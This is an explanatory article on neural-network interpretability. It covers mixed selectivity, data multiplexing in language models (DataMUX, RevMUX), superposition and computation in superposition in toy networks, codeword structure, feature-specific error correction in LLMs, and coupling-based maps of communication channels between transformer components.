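A neuron that responds to several variables is not necessarily multiplexing them. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues introduced the term "mixed selectivity" in 2013 for neurons in the prefrontal cortex. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* defines it as a neuron's capacity to encode a combination of internal and external variables. The variables' effects add up in linear mixing, but in nonlinear mixing, which is what most neuroscientists now mean by "mixed selectivity", the effect of one variable depends on the value of another.

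Nonlinear mixing is useful because it makes new variables easy to read. Suppose an animal has to turn left if a remembered cue m differs from a visible cue v, and right if they match, where each cue is 0 or 1. No threshold on a weighted sum of m and v gives the right answer in all four cases. Adding a neuron that fires only when both cues are 1, so that its output is mv, solves the problem:

m + v − 2mv

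equals 1 when the cues differ and 0 when they match. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports neurons of this kind in a navigation task, where each responded to one combination of memory and vision and relatively few of them could represent the direction of the reward accurately.

The mv neuron outputs 0 for three of the four combinations, so m and v can't be recovered from its output. It combines its inputs to compute something, whereas a multiplexer has to keep them recoverable. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixing also makes a code more reliable, whatever the task and even if the decoder isn't linear. A population of neurons can have this benefit without any single neuron keeping the variables separate.

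How common such neurons are depends on the brain area. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports more of them in monkeys' prefrontal cortex than in their parietal cortex. Researchers also use the term "mixed selectivity" for artificial networks, sometimes more loosely. In *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, 21.6% of units in a recurrent network responded to both the task's rule and the sensory stimulus. The paper calls this mixed selectivity, but a unit that simply added the two inputs could also respond to both.

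### Networks that multiplex in the literal sense

A single forward pass has no time slots, so an ordinary network can't alternate between inputs as the monkeys' neurons seem to, but researchers can add the missing dynamics. *Oscillations in an artificial neural network convert competing inputs* describes a network that was trained to recognise single letters and produced a blend when it was shown two at once. Its designers then made each unit less responsive for a while after it had been active, and the network began to alternate between the letters. Adding rhythmic inhibition made the alternation stable.

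DataMUX, which Vishvak Murahari and colleagues introduced in 2022, works without such a rhythm. To save computation, it puts a mixer in front of a language model that combines several texts into one representation. The model processes this representation in one pass, and a demixer turns the result into a separate representation for each text, so each gets its own answer. The mixer and demixer are usually linear layers, and the whole model has to be trained along with them.

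Xu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *RevMUX*, designed a version that can leave the language model unchanged. For two texts, it works as follows:

1. Each text goes through the model's early layers separately.
2. A linear map halves the length of each resulting vector, giving i₁ and i₂.
3. The mixer computes o₁ = i₁ + F(i₂) and o₂ = i₂ + G(o₁), where F and G are small trained networks, and joins o₁ and o₂ into one vector of the original length.
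4. The model's remaining layers process this vector.
5. The demixer splits the result in two and reverses the mixing, first computing i₂ = o₂ − G(o₁) and then i₁ = o₁ − F(i₂).
6. Another linear map restores each vector to full length, and the model's usual output layer gives an answer for each text.

Suppose i₁ is 3, i₂ is 2, F doubles its input and G negates it. Then o₁ = 3 + 4 = 7 and o₂ = 2 − 7 = −5. Going backwards, i₂ = −5 + 7 = 2 and i₁ = 7 − 4 = 3. The recovery is exact here, but in RevMUX the model's later layers change the vector between mixing and unmixing. The mixer and demixer are therefore trained to give each text nearly the same final vector as it would have had on its own.

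The table gives average scores on four classification tasks, including judging sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. T5-Large is a larger language model than BERT.

| System | Texts per pass | Average score | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 | 83.18 | 100% |
| DataMUX with BERT | 2 | 81.20 | 180% |
| RevMUX, BERT unchanged | 2 | 81.22 | 154% |
| RevMUX, BERT trained further | 2 | 81.78 | 154% |
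| T5-Large | 1 | 91.93 | 100% |
| RevMUX, T5-Large unchanged | 2 | 82.64 | 143% |

Mixing lowered BERT's score by only about two points, but it lowered T5-Large's by more than nine. Most of that loss comes from one inference task, where T5-Large's accuracy fell from 87.36% to 65.01%. On sentiment it fell only from 95.96% to 92.81%. Llama 3 8B scored higher with RevMUX (86.35) than without it (78.16), but the mixer and demixer had been trained on the tasks and the plain model had not, so this comparison doesn't show that mixing causes no loss.

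Adding more signals also reduces accuracy. In *Semantic Multiplexing* (2025), an image classifier was right 97.01% of the time with two tasks at once and 93.09% with eight.

The word "multiplexing" fits these systems despite their errors, because all five parts are in the network: the sender (the mixer), the message (the separate texts), the medium (the combined vector), the reader (the demixer) and the codebook (the weights of the mixer and demixer). The texts are also all present on every pass, so the demixer can't rely on any of them being absent.

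### Superposition relies on absence

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a group of researchers mostly at the AI company Anthropic trained very small networks on artificial data. Each of n features was 0 with a chosen probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list of features x into a shorter vector h and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

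Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives the dot product of h with each direction, and b is a list of adjustable constants. Training minimised the squared error, with more weight on the features the researchers had designated as more important.

With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on features that were usually active stored only the two most important, at right angles. When the features were rarely active, it stored more by letting their directions overlap. Five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU, networks never stored more features than they had dimensions, however rarely the features were active.

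Overlap between features does most of its harm when they are active together, which happens less often when features are rare. If five independent features are each active 5% of the time, exactly one is active on about 20.4% of inputs, and two or more on only about 2.3%. If each is active half the time, two or more are active on 81% of inputs.

Shi and colleagues compare the error from storing two features as the difference h = f₁ − f₂, as in the earlier example, with the error from dropping one feature. If each feature is present with probability 0.1, storing one and always guessing 0 for the other gives an average squared error of 0.1. Storing the difference gives 0.02 in total, because both estimates are wrong only when both features are present. It is the better choice whenever the probability is below 1/2. As features become rarer, trained toy models tend to switch abruptly from dropping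 a feature to storing it in superposition.

### Three features in a plane

Another example from Shi and colleagues shows exactly what goes wrong when too many features are active. Three features have directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The dot product of any two directions is −0.5. The features are never negative. The decoder takes the dot product of h with each direction and then applies ReLU.

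| Feature values | h | Dot products | Decoder's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | (0.75, 0.43) | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The decoder recovers a single active feature exactly at any strength, because all the cross-talk is negative and ReLU removes it. With two equally active features, the decoder finds both but halves their values. In the third row, it misses the weaker feature completely.

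A better decoder can recover the true values in the middle rows. It subtracts the smallest of the three dot products from each of them and multiplies the results by 2/3. For the third row, this gives 1, 0.5 and 0. The method works whenever at least one of the features is absent.

No decoder can correct the error in the last row. The three directions add up to zero, so h is the same when all three features are equally active as when none is. For the same reason, the values 2, 1 and 1 give the same h as 1, 0 and 0. The better decoder's correct answers depend on the assumption that some feature is inactive, which can't be checked from h.

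The third sender in the code-division example is in the same situation. An engineer would lengthen the patterns to make room, but a layer has a fixed number of dimensions. Superposition differs from multiplexing because the decoder's key, the set of feature directions, stops working when too many features are active, and nothing in the network prevents that. The features can be separated only because the data rarely activates them together. Overlap alone is not the difference, since some mobile phone systems also use codes that overlap slightly. Nor is a missing key, since the toy network's decoder has one.

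"Toy Models of Superposition" makes only cautious claims about how far its results extend to real networks. The researchers chose the features and could read each feature's direction from the weights. In a trained language model, the features and their directions both have to be estimated.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition is one explanation for the polysemantic neurons that interpretability researchers often find. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to respond to more than one feature. But Shi and colleagues use a simple rotation to show that neurons can be polysemantic even when the layer doesn't store more features than it has neurons.

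If two neurons represent two features along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes each neuron respond to both features, so both neurons look polysemantic. The directions are still at right angles, however, so the two features fit into two dimensions without overlap. If the features have the values 3 and 1, the neurons output about 1.41 and 2.83. The dot products of these outputs with the two directions give back exactly 3 and 1, and this works without ReLU and even when both features are present.

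These are the two senders from the code-division example, with the numbers on the line divided by √2. A rotated layer is therefore better suited to multiplexing than a layer in superposition, though it multiplexes only if later components separate the two signals.

Whether such a rotation is surprising depends on the layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* says a layer has a "privileged basis" when something in its design gives individual units a special role. An MLP layer has one because it applies its activation function to each unit separately, which may encourage features to line up with units. The residual stream, which one can rotate without changing the model's behaviour, does not obviously have one, so a single coordinate there that responds to several features is not evidence of superposition.

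Even in an MLP layer, a neuron can look polysemantic for other reasons. One way to multiply x by y is to compute

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

A network may have some units that track x + y and others that track x − y. Each unit responds to both variables, although there are only two to store. A neuron may also track one concept that the researcher doesn't recognise. A unit that responds both to heating a gas and to mixing two gases might puzzle someone who had never heard of entropy.

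### Choosing the word

The right word depends on what the researcher has shown:

- **Polysemantic:** one unit responds to several unrelated features. This describes the unit and doesn't explain it.
- **Nonlinear mixed selectivity:** a unit's response to one variable depends on the value of another. The variables need not be recoverable.
- **Superposition:** a layer has more features than dimensions, their directions overlap, and a stated decoder recovers them when few are active. The researcher should also test what happens as more become active.
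- **Multiplexing:** a component of the network separates several independent signals even when all of them are present. The researcher should name the component and what it uses to tell the signals apart.

Suppose a researcher claims layer 12 "multiplexes" the sentiment and the topic of film reviews because linear probes recover both. Nearly every review has both, so one is rarely absent when the other is present. Two variables also fit easily into 768 dimensions without overlapping, so these two alone give no reason to suspect superposition. To justify "multiplexes", the researcher would have to find later components that respond to one variable but not to changes in the other.

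## Showing that a network has a code of its own

When a probe recovers sentiment from layer 12, the researcher has supplied the codebook. In a few small networks, researchers have found a codebook in the network's weights, along with the part of the network that relies on it, so "code" comes close to its engineering meaning there.

### What makes a good code

In coding theory, the branch of mathematics that grew out of Shannon's work on protecting messages against noise, a code is a set of *codewords*, such as strings of 0s and 1s. A separate rule, the encoding map, gives each message its codeword. The Hamming distance between two codewords is the number of positions in which they differ. Take these four codewords:

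00000, 11100, 00111, 11011.

Any two of the four codewords differ in at least three positions. If noise turns 11100 into 01100, the result is not a codeword, so a receiver can detect the error. 01100 differs from 11100 in one position and from every other codeword in at least two, so choosing the nearest codeword also corrects the error. The code is redundant because it uses five digits when two would be enough to number four messages.

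Neuroscientists generally use "neural code" for the encoding map from stimuli to responses, because that is the part they don't know. In *Combinatorial neural codes from a mathematical coding theory perspective*, Curto, Itskov and colleagues (2012) asked whether neural codes are good at correcting errors. They simulated 75 neurons, each of which was on if the stimulus fell within its receptive field and off otherwise. Place cells behave roughly like this, each firing when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Curto and colleagues flipped some neurons at random and had a decoder pick the most likely codeword. It recovered the right one less than 80% of the time in every condition they plotted. With random codes of the same size and about as many active neurons, the decoder was almost always right when few neurons fired by mistake.

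A corridor with three place cells shows why. If their fields overlap, the cells produce 100, 110, 010, 011 and 001 as an animal walks along it, with only one neuron changing at a time. If the animal is at 110 and the second neuron fails to fire, the result is 100, the codeword for the neighbouring place, so no decoder can detect the error. But the error is small, and when Curto and colleagues counted near misses as correct, the simulated neurons did about as well as the random codes. The simulated neurons' codewords also tended to differ more for places that were further apart, which was not true of the random codes. Curto and colleagues suggest that the redundancy mainly reflects the layout of the space. So redundant activity doesn't show that a network has an error-correcting code. To show that, a researcher has to find the codewords and measure the distances between them.

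In a network without random noise, errors come from cross-talk between features that share neurons, not from flipped digits. Cross-talk stays small when the codewords have few neurons in common.

### The network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons

*Computation in superposition* means that a layer computes more non-linear functions than it has neurons. This is a stronger claim than saying that the layer stores more features than it has dimensions. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built a small network that seemed to compute in superposition, to test a method for splitting a network's weights into components.

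Each of the network's 100 input features was usually 0 and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. For each feature x, it had to output x + ReLU(x). A residual connection passed x on, as in a transformer, and a layer of 50 neurons had to add ReLU(x).

An easy solution is to give 50 of the features a neuron each and ignore the rest. When an ignored feature is present, the squared error is 0 if x is negative and x² if x is positive, which averages 1/6. Over all 100 features the average is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network did better than this, so its neurons together appeared to be computing more than 50 features. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" instead of computation in superposition, because they suspected that the network's solution depended less on the features being rare than computation in superposition should.

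Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, a paper they first presented at a 2025 workshop, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The features entered a 1,000-dimensional residual stream along fixed random directions, which overlapped slightly. Suppose that the directions of features 1 and 2 have a dot product of 0.03, and that only feature 2 is present, with a value of 1. The residual connection then adds 0.03 to the output for feature 1, where the right answer is 0. The neurons therefore had a second job, which was to cancel these leaks. Their real target was

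y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M contains the corrections, such as −0.03 for this pair.

To test whether M mattered, Bhagat and colleagues trained the 50 neurons directly on this target and varied M. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the easy solution on sparse inputs. With random matrices, its loss fell as the typical entry size grew to about 0.03, then rose. When they trained a network with M and then continued training without it, the loss went straight back to that of the easy solution. They did not fully work out how the network uses M, which may be why the title includes "probably". But if the neurons had been computing all 100 functions, the advantage should have survived without M.

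The episode shows why counting is not enough. *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that the same is true of real layers, because several mechanisms are consistent with a layer having far more features than dimensions. A layer's width alone therefore does not show that it computes in superposition.

### Codewords of five to seven neurons

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x). Each feature was present 2% of the time, so each input had two features on average. Training on squared error still produced the easy solution. They then replaced squared error with the average fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily.

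Raising errors to the fourth power instead of squaring them can change which solution is best. Suppose one network has an error of 0 on half the features and 1 on the other half, while another has an error of 0.8 on all of them. The first has the lower mean squared error, at 0.5 against 0.64, but the second has the lower mean fourth-power error, at 0.41 against 0.5.

The network trained on the fourth power of the error computed all 100 functions about equally well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how much the squared error varied across features by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half share the same error. It was 0.999 after training on squared error, and between 0.028 and 0.046 for every higher power they tried, from 2.5 to 8.

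The network did this by giving each feature an input weight of about 0.34 to a few neurons and about −0.02 to all the others. When a feature has a positive value, its few neurons become active and the ReLU sets the rest to zero. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call these few neurons the feature's codeword. Each codeword had five to seven neurons, averaging 5.5, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords.

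Two five-neuron codewords with one neuron in common have a Hamming distance of 8, since each has four neurons that the other lacks. Even so, a decoder that averaged the activity of each codeword's neurons would read an absent feature as one-fifth present whenever the other was active. The trained network limits these false readings by making all its outputs somewhat too small. This makes it slightly less accurate on the features that are present but reduces the error on the many more that are absent.

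### Swapping codewords and replacing the decoder

A pattern in the weights might still be irrelevant to how the network identifies a feature. In the *swap test*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produced on its own codeword, placed them on the neurons of another feature's codeword, and ran the rest of the network. Suppose that feature A's codeword is neurons 3, 8, 21, 30 and 44, and feature B's is neurons 5, 8, 17, 29 and 41. They would put A's five activations on B's five neurons. If the exact sizes of the activations identified the feature, the strongest output might still be A. They tried every pair of features with codewords of equal length, and in 100% of cases the strongest output was the feature whose neurons received the activations. The network therefore identifies a feature by which neurons are active.

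The output weights serve as the reader of the code. With 100 features and 50 neurons, no matrix can exactly undo the input weights, so the standard approximation is the pseudoinverse. The learned output weights had a cosine similarity of 0.996 with a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, where 1 means identical up to scale. Replacing the learned output weights with that scaled pseudoinverse raised the loss by only 15%.

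Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the pseudoinverse. They then did the same with codewords they had designed themselves.

| Network | Loss, relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1.00 |
| Output weights replaced by a scaled pseudoinverse | 1.15 |
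| Output weights tied to a scaled pseudoinverse throughout training | 1.05 |
| Learned codewords and three numbers | 1.13 |
| Best designed codewords and three numbers | 1.12 |
| Random codewords and three numbers | 1.90 |
| Easy solution, ignoring half the features | About 28 |
| Random network | About 56 |

The best of the designed codes gave every feature five neurons, spread the features evenly across the neurons and kept the overlaps small. It did as well as the learned codewords, so which neurons are assigned to which feature hardly matters, as Merker's strict definition of a code requires. The main open question is why the weights within codewords vary. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, but this accounts for only about 67% of the variation.

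In the five-part check, the sender is the input weights and the neurons, the medium is the 50 activations, the reader is the output weights, and the codebook is the pattern of large weights. The network contains all four. The researchers supplied the fifth part, the message, by designing the features and choosing how often each occurs.

Still, the network doesn't correct errors the way an engineer's decoder does. On average two features are present at once, and where their codewords overlap, their activity adds up. Each output is then a weighted sum of this activity, which can reduce cross-talk but can't select the nearest valid codeword.

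A network's low cross-talk may also owe little to training. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trained 400 small networks and compared the cross-talk in their codes, using the best linear readout, with the theoretical minimum. With 50 neurons and 100 features, cross-talk was 1.0006 times the minimum after training on the fourth power of the error and 18.56 times the minimum after training on squared error. An untrained random code reached 1.0187 times the minimum. Researchers therefore need to compare a trained code with a random code of the same shape before crediting training for low cross-talk. Training did bring a smaller benefit. With 200 neurons, a linear threshold could typically detect every feature reliably with up to eight features active, compared with six for the random code.

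### Codes that bring inputs together

The codewords in the 50-neuron network keep features separate. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) describes *feature channel coding*, in which a codeword also brings together the inputs of a logical operation. The "channel" is the set of neurons that combine those inputs.

Suppose a network has to detect when x₃ and x₆ are both true, where true is 1 and false is 0. A neuron with a weight of 1 from each input can compute this as

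ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1),

which is 1 if both inputs are true and 0 otherwise. In one of Adler and colleagues' examples, neurons 4 and 10 both do this, so x₃ and x₆ have the same codeword, {4, 10}.

The same layer also computes "x₂ and x₄" and "x₇ and x₉", and the codewords for these two operations share neuron 2. If only x₂ and x₇ are true, neuron 2 receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the same value it would receive if only x₂ and x₄ were true. Every other neuron in the two codewords receives 1 − 1 = 0. A later layer that reads whole codewords therefore gets only a weak false signal, which is the advantage of using several neurons for each operation.

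This would be a bad code for transmission. Engineers give different messages different codewords, but here x₃ and x₆ share one by design. As with the mv neuron described earlier, the output shows only whether both inputs are true, so you can't always recover the inputs from it.

Adler and colleagues designed that example by hand, then checked whether training produces anything similar. They trained a network with 16 true-or-false inputs and 16 neurons to answer "true" if both inputs in at least one of eight pairs were true. In the neurons that count towards "true", the two inputs of each pair had nearly identical weights. The pair x₃ and x₁₁ shared six neurons (0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15). Inputs x₃ and x₄, which belong to different pairs, shared only neurons 0 and 4. When x₃ and x₄ were both true, neuron 3, which counts towards "false", also became active and offset the weak, mistaken signal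 for "true".

These codes can be read from the weights without running the network. For each input, Adler and colleagues found the other input whose weights matched most closely, ignoring signs, and guessed that the two formed a pair. When the network had enough training data to learn its task well, these guesses almost always recovered the whole formula.

The weights can also reveal an unexpected method. Adler and colleagues trained another network to check that every one of eight pairs contained at least one true input. They expected its neurons to detect a true input in each pair. Instead, the neurons detected pairs with no true input, and the network output "false" if they detected any. The two methods are logically equivalent, so the network's answers could not have shown which one it used.

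In another task, the network was trained to detect whether a string of 128 digits contained four 1s in a row. Each possible position had a code averaging about 13 neurons, and codes for different positions shared about two. The researchers wrote a simple decoder that used these codes to list the positions of the runs. In a printed sample of 40 strings, the list was exactly right for 33, although the network was trained only to output yes or no.

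The 16-neuron network was not computing in superposition, since it had only eight pairs and could have given each its own neuron. Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping codes because there are many more of them than non-overlapping ones. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show in theory how a layer can compute "and" for more pairs than it has neurons. They connect each neuron to a random set of inputs and estimate each "and" by averaging the neurons connected to both of its inputs. Shi and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee that training will produce such weights.

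Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every pairwise "and" available to a linear readout if few inputs are true at once. A probe that finds "x₃ and x₆" may therefore have found something that the network never learned and doesn't use. The matching weights in Adler and colleagues' networks are better evidence, because training produced them much more often than chance would.

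Average accuracy can mislead too. A layer with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs of features. If it gets one pair wrong on every input, its error rate is about 0.0002%, yet it never produces a completely correct output. *The Ball and the Box* therefore recommends that anyone claiming computation in superposition state which standard of success they are using.

### Looking for such codes in language models

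All these networks are small, and their designers knew the features in advance. Researchers have not yet demonstrated codewords like these in a large language model. The closest evidence concerns error correction. When a network computes in superposition, cross-talk can build up over many layers. Hänni and colleagues' theoretical networks prevent this with extra layers that reduce the cross-talk but preserve the features. Such a network should respond less to a change along an arbitrary direction than to one along a feature's direction.

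Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction in six language models. They turned the residual stream's vector at an early layer towards a chosen direction and measured the effect near the end of the network. Small turns had almost no effect. They then found how large a turn had to be to cross a set threshold, both for single directions and for mixtures of two, and fitted the formula

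aᵖ + bᵖ = 1.

Here a and b are the two parts of a mixture that just reaches the threshold, each as a fraction of the change needed along that direction alone. If p is 2, only the overall size of the change matters, so an even mixture needs to be as large as a change along a single direction. If p is 2.3, the even mixture needs to be about 5% larger, so the model is more sensitive to the single directions than to the mixture.

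In Gemma 2 9B, the median p was 2.30 for directions that separate prompts differing in one concept, such as gender or verb tense, and 2.02 for random directions. The concept directions gave similar results in the other five models. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true features and fell towards 2 as the researchers turned the directions away from them. The language models' true features might therefore have higher values of p than the approximate directions tested.

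The result could also arise because the models learned a general robustness to small changes, or because they pull unusual activations back towards those that ordinary text produces. The experiment did not identify any codewords or the components that would correct the errors. In preliminary work, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for the directions with the highest p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so a p above 2 is not enough to identify a feature.

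## Describing connections inside a transformer as channels

A language model's weights show which components could pass signals to which others, even where nobody has found a codebook. Interpretability researchers often call these connections channels, following Elhage and colleagues, who called the residual stream a communication channel.

Because components write to the stream by addition and read from it through fixed linear maps, these connections are easy to calculate. Suppose a component turns its internal activity u into the vector Wu, and everything else in the stream adds up to x. A later component with the read matrix R then receives

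R(x + Wu) = Rx + RWu.

The second term is the first component's exact contribution, and the matrix RW depends only on the weights. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of matrices like RW *virtual weights*, because they act like direct connections between components that may be many layers apart. Real models also normalise the stream before each read. Researchers can fold most of this step into R, leaving only a scale factor at each token position that varies with the text.

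An attention head computes *queries*, *keys* and *values* from the stream. It compares the query at the current position with the key at each earlier position to determine where to attend, then copies values from those positions. An earlier head can therefore affect where a later head attends, by changing the later head's queries or keys, or what it copies, by changing its values.

### The coupling coefficient

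To measure how well a writer and a reader line up, Elhage and colleagues divided the size of RW by the sizes of R and W:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖).

The size of a matrix here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) extended this score from pairs of attention heads to every kind of component and called it the coupling coefficient. It runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights, since doubling W doubles both the numerator and the denominator.

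A single neuron reads along one direction and writes along one direction, so for two neurons C is the cosine of the angle between the writer's and the reader's directions, ignoring its sign. If one neuron writes along (0.6, 0.8) and another reads along (1, 0), C is 0.6. Attention heads use many directions, and for them C² is a weighted average of squared cosines:

C² = Σ pₖ qₗ cos² θₖₗ.

Here pₖ is the share of the reader's squared weight on its k-th direction, qₗ is the writer's share on its l-th direction, and θₖₗ is the angle between those two directions.

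The chance level follows from this formula. The squared coordinates of a random direction of length 1 add up to 1. With d dimensions and no reason for one coordinate to be larger than another, each squared coordinate averages 1/d. The same is true of the squared cosine between a random direction and any fixed one. Since C² is a weighted average of squared cosines,

E[C²] = 1/d.

For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small this is about 0.0013, so a typical chance value of C is its square root, about 0.036.

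C is easy to mistake for a measure of how much gets through. Take a stream with only two dimensions, where chance is 0.5, and a reader that puts 90% of its squared weight on the first dimension and 10% on the second. Three writers that each send one number along each dimension give these results:

| Writer's shares | The reader receives the two numbers multiplied by | C² |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.82 |
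| 50% and 50% | 0.67 and 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.18 |

In every row the reader receives both numbers, and without noise it could recover them exactly by dividing. Yet the last pair scores far below chance. In 768 dimensions, a writer and reader that pass on the whole vector unchanged score 1/768, the chance level. Wang intended this, because a pair that matches equally well in every direction shows no selective alignment. Two components with a low C can therefore still communicate, and only a C of zero means that nothing passes directly between them.

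### Channels of one or two dimensions

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for the connections behind a behaviour that other researchers had traced in GPT-2 Small. In the test sentences, John and Mary go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model should predict "Mary" as the next word. "Inhibition heads" steer a later "mover head" away from the repeated name, so that it copies the other name.

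Scores for whole heads were too noisy to reliably separate heads known to interact from random ones, so Merullo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 parts, each writing along a single direction. One part of an inhibition head in layer 8 then scored five standard deviations above the average. Removing the highest-scoring part of a single inhibition head generally weakened the mover head's preference for the right name by 7% to 14%, but made little difference for one of the four heads.

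They also replaced an inhibition head's output with chosen points along its one direction. Shifting the output one way made the mover head avoid the first name, and shifting it the other way made it avoid the second, whichever name was correct. The signal therefore indicates a position in the sentence, not a particular name. Merullo and colleagues found channels of one or two dimensions for connections through queries and values. They found no such channel for the key connection of an *induction head*, a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

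The inhibition heads also help GPT-2 Small work out which item in a list is missing from a second, shuffled list. Varying the outputs of three heads together gave a three-dimensional space in which different regions directed the mover head to different list positions. With about nine or ten items, the regions became small and began to break up. Setting the three outputs to a region corresponding to the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three items, but helped less with long lists. Merullo and colleagues describe the channel as reaching capacity, meaning that the model can separate only a limited number of positions, which is not capacity in Shannon's sense.

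### A map of whole models

Wang started from the weights instead, and scored every possible connection before considering any behaviour. A connection is possible if the writer comes early enough for the reader to receive its output. The resulting map, released in August 2026, covers three sizes of GPT-2, one GPT-Neo model and three Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. The smallest models have about 633 million possible connections and the largest about 134 billion, nearly all between neurons. Scoring them took 15 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 11 minutes for the largest model on one consumer graphics card.

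Depending on the model, 70% to 89% of the connections between heads had scores more than two standard deviations from chance. For connections through keys in GPT-2 Small, 55% scored at least that far above chance and 34% at least that far below. In a network with random weights, only about 2% were that far from chance on either side, so training produces the pattern. In two Pythia models with saved training checkpoints, most of the high scores appeared within the first thousand steps, and most of the low ones appeared later.

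Because so many connections score far from chance, a high score alone is poor evidence that a connection is special. Wang therefore compared each connection with others of the same kind that span the same number of layers, and kept those that stood out. This left 1,051 of the 28,512 candidate connections between GPT-2 Small's heads. A standard clustering method divided the connected heads into five communities, and one community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads.

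To test this community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens, followed by the same tokens again. The model can predict the second half only by copying from the first, so the drop in its average loss from the first half to the second measures its copying ability. The drop was 12.40 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Wang then froze the outputs of various heads at their averages, so they no longer varied with the text.

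| Heads frozen in GPT-2 Small | Copying ability lost |
|---|---|
| All 30 heads in the community | 94.7% |
| 30 random heads from the same layers | 1.9% (median) |
| The five induction heads | 60.8% |
| The other 25 heads | 72.9% |
| One of those 25, which attends to the previous token | 1.9% |
| The remaining 24 | 13.5% |

The last three rows suggest that the previous-token head and the other 24 heads can partly compensate for each other, since freezing all 25 did far more damage than expected from the two separate results. The five induction heads alone therefore don't account for the model's copying. Freezing the whole community had a similar effect in GPT-2 Medium, but the comparison was less clear in some other models. In GPT-Neo, freezing random heads also destroyed most of the copying ability, and in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the community contained 443 of the 1,024 heads.

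Freezing a head changes what every later component receives from it. The experiment shows that these heads matter together for copying, but not that the signals travel along the connections on the map. To test one connection, a researcher would have to change only what a single reader receives from a single writer.

Wang also looked in the stream for directions that many heads share. For each direction, Wang added up its squared coupling with the matrices of all the heads and with the embedding and unembedding matrices. From the ten directions with the highest totals, Wang picked the two whose link to a token's position was strongest relative to their link to its identity. Wang deleted both before every layer and before the final unembedding, then compared the damage with that from deleting the top two principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

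| Model | Copying lost, map's directions | Extra surprise on ordinary text, nats | Copying lost, principal components | Extra surprise on ordinary text, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 87.4% | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 88.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 Large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 86.6% | 3.4 |
| Pythia 160M | 95.8% | 8.1 | 42.0% | 3.8 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 78.0% | 7.2 |
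| Pythia 6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 84.5% | 8.2 |

Deleting two random directions reduced these models' copying ability by at most 3%. Wang left out GPT-Neo because random deletions reduced its copying ability by 60% to 98%.

Wang calls the two directions an "induction-critical subspace". The name is reasonable for GPT-2, because deleting them removed most of the model's copying ability and harmed its prediction of ordinary text much less than deleting the principal components did. The name is misleading for Pythia, where the extra 8.1 nats of surprise mean that the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell by a factor of about 3,300. The model had lost most of its ability to predict text of any kind, so its failure to copy is weak evidence that the two directions matter for copying in particular.

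### How far the radio analogy goes

Wang compares the residual stream to a wide radio band on which each component transmits and receives on its own frequencies. In the formula for C², the squared cosine shows whether the sender and receiver are tuned alike, q is how strongly the sender transmits on a frequency, and p is how much the receiver amplifies it. The comparison describes the arithmetic well, because radio signals also add up on their way to the receiver, which then picks out one part of the total.

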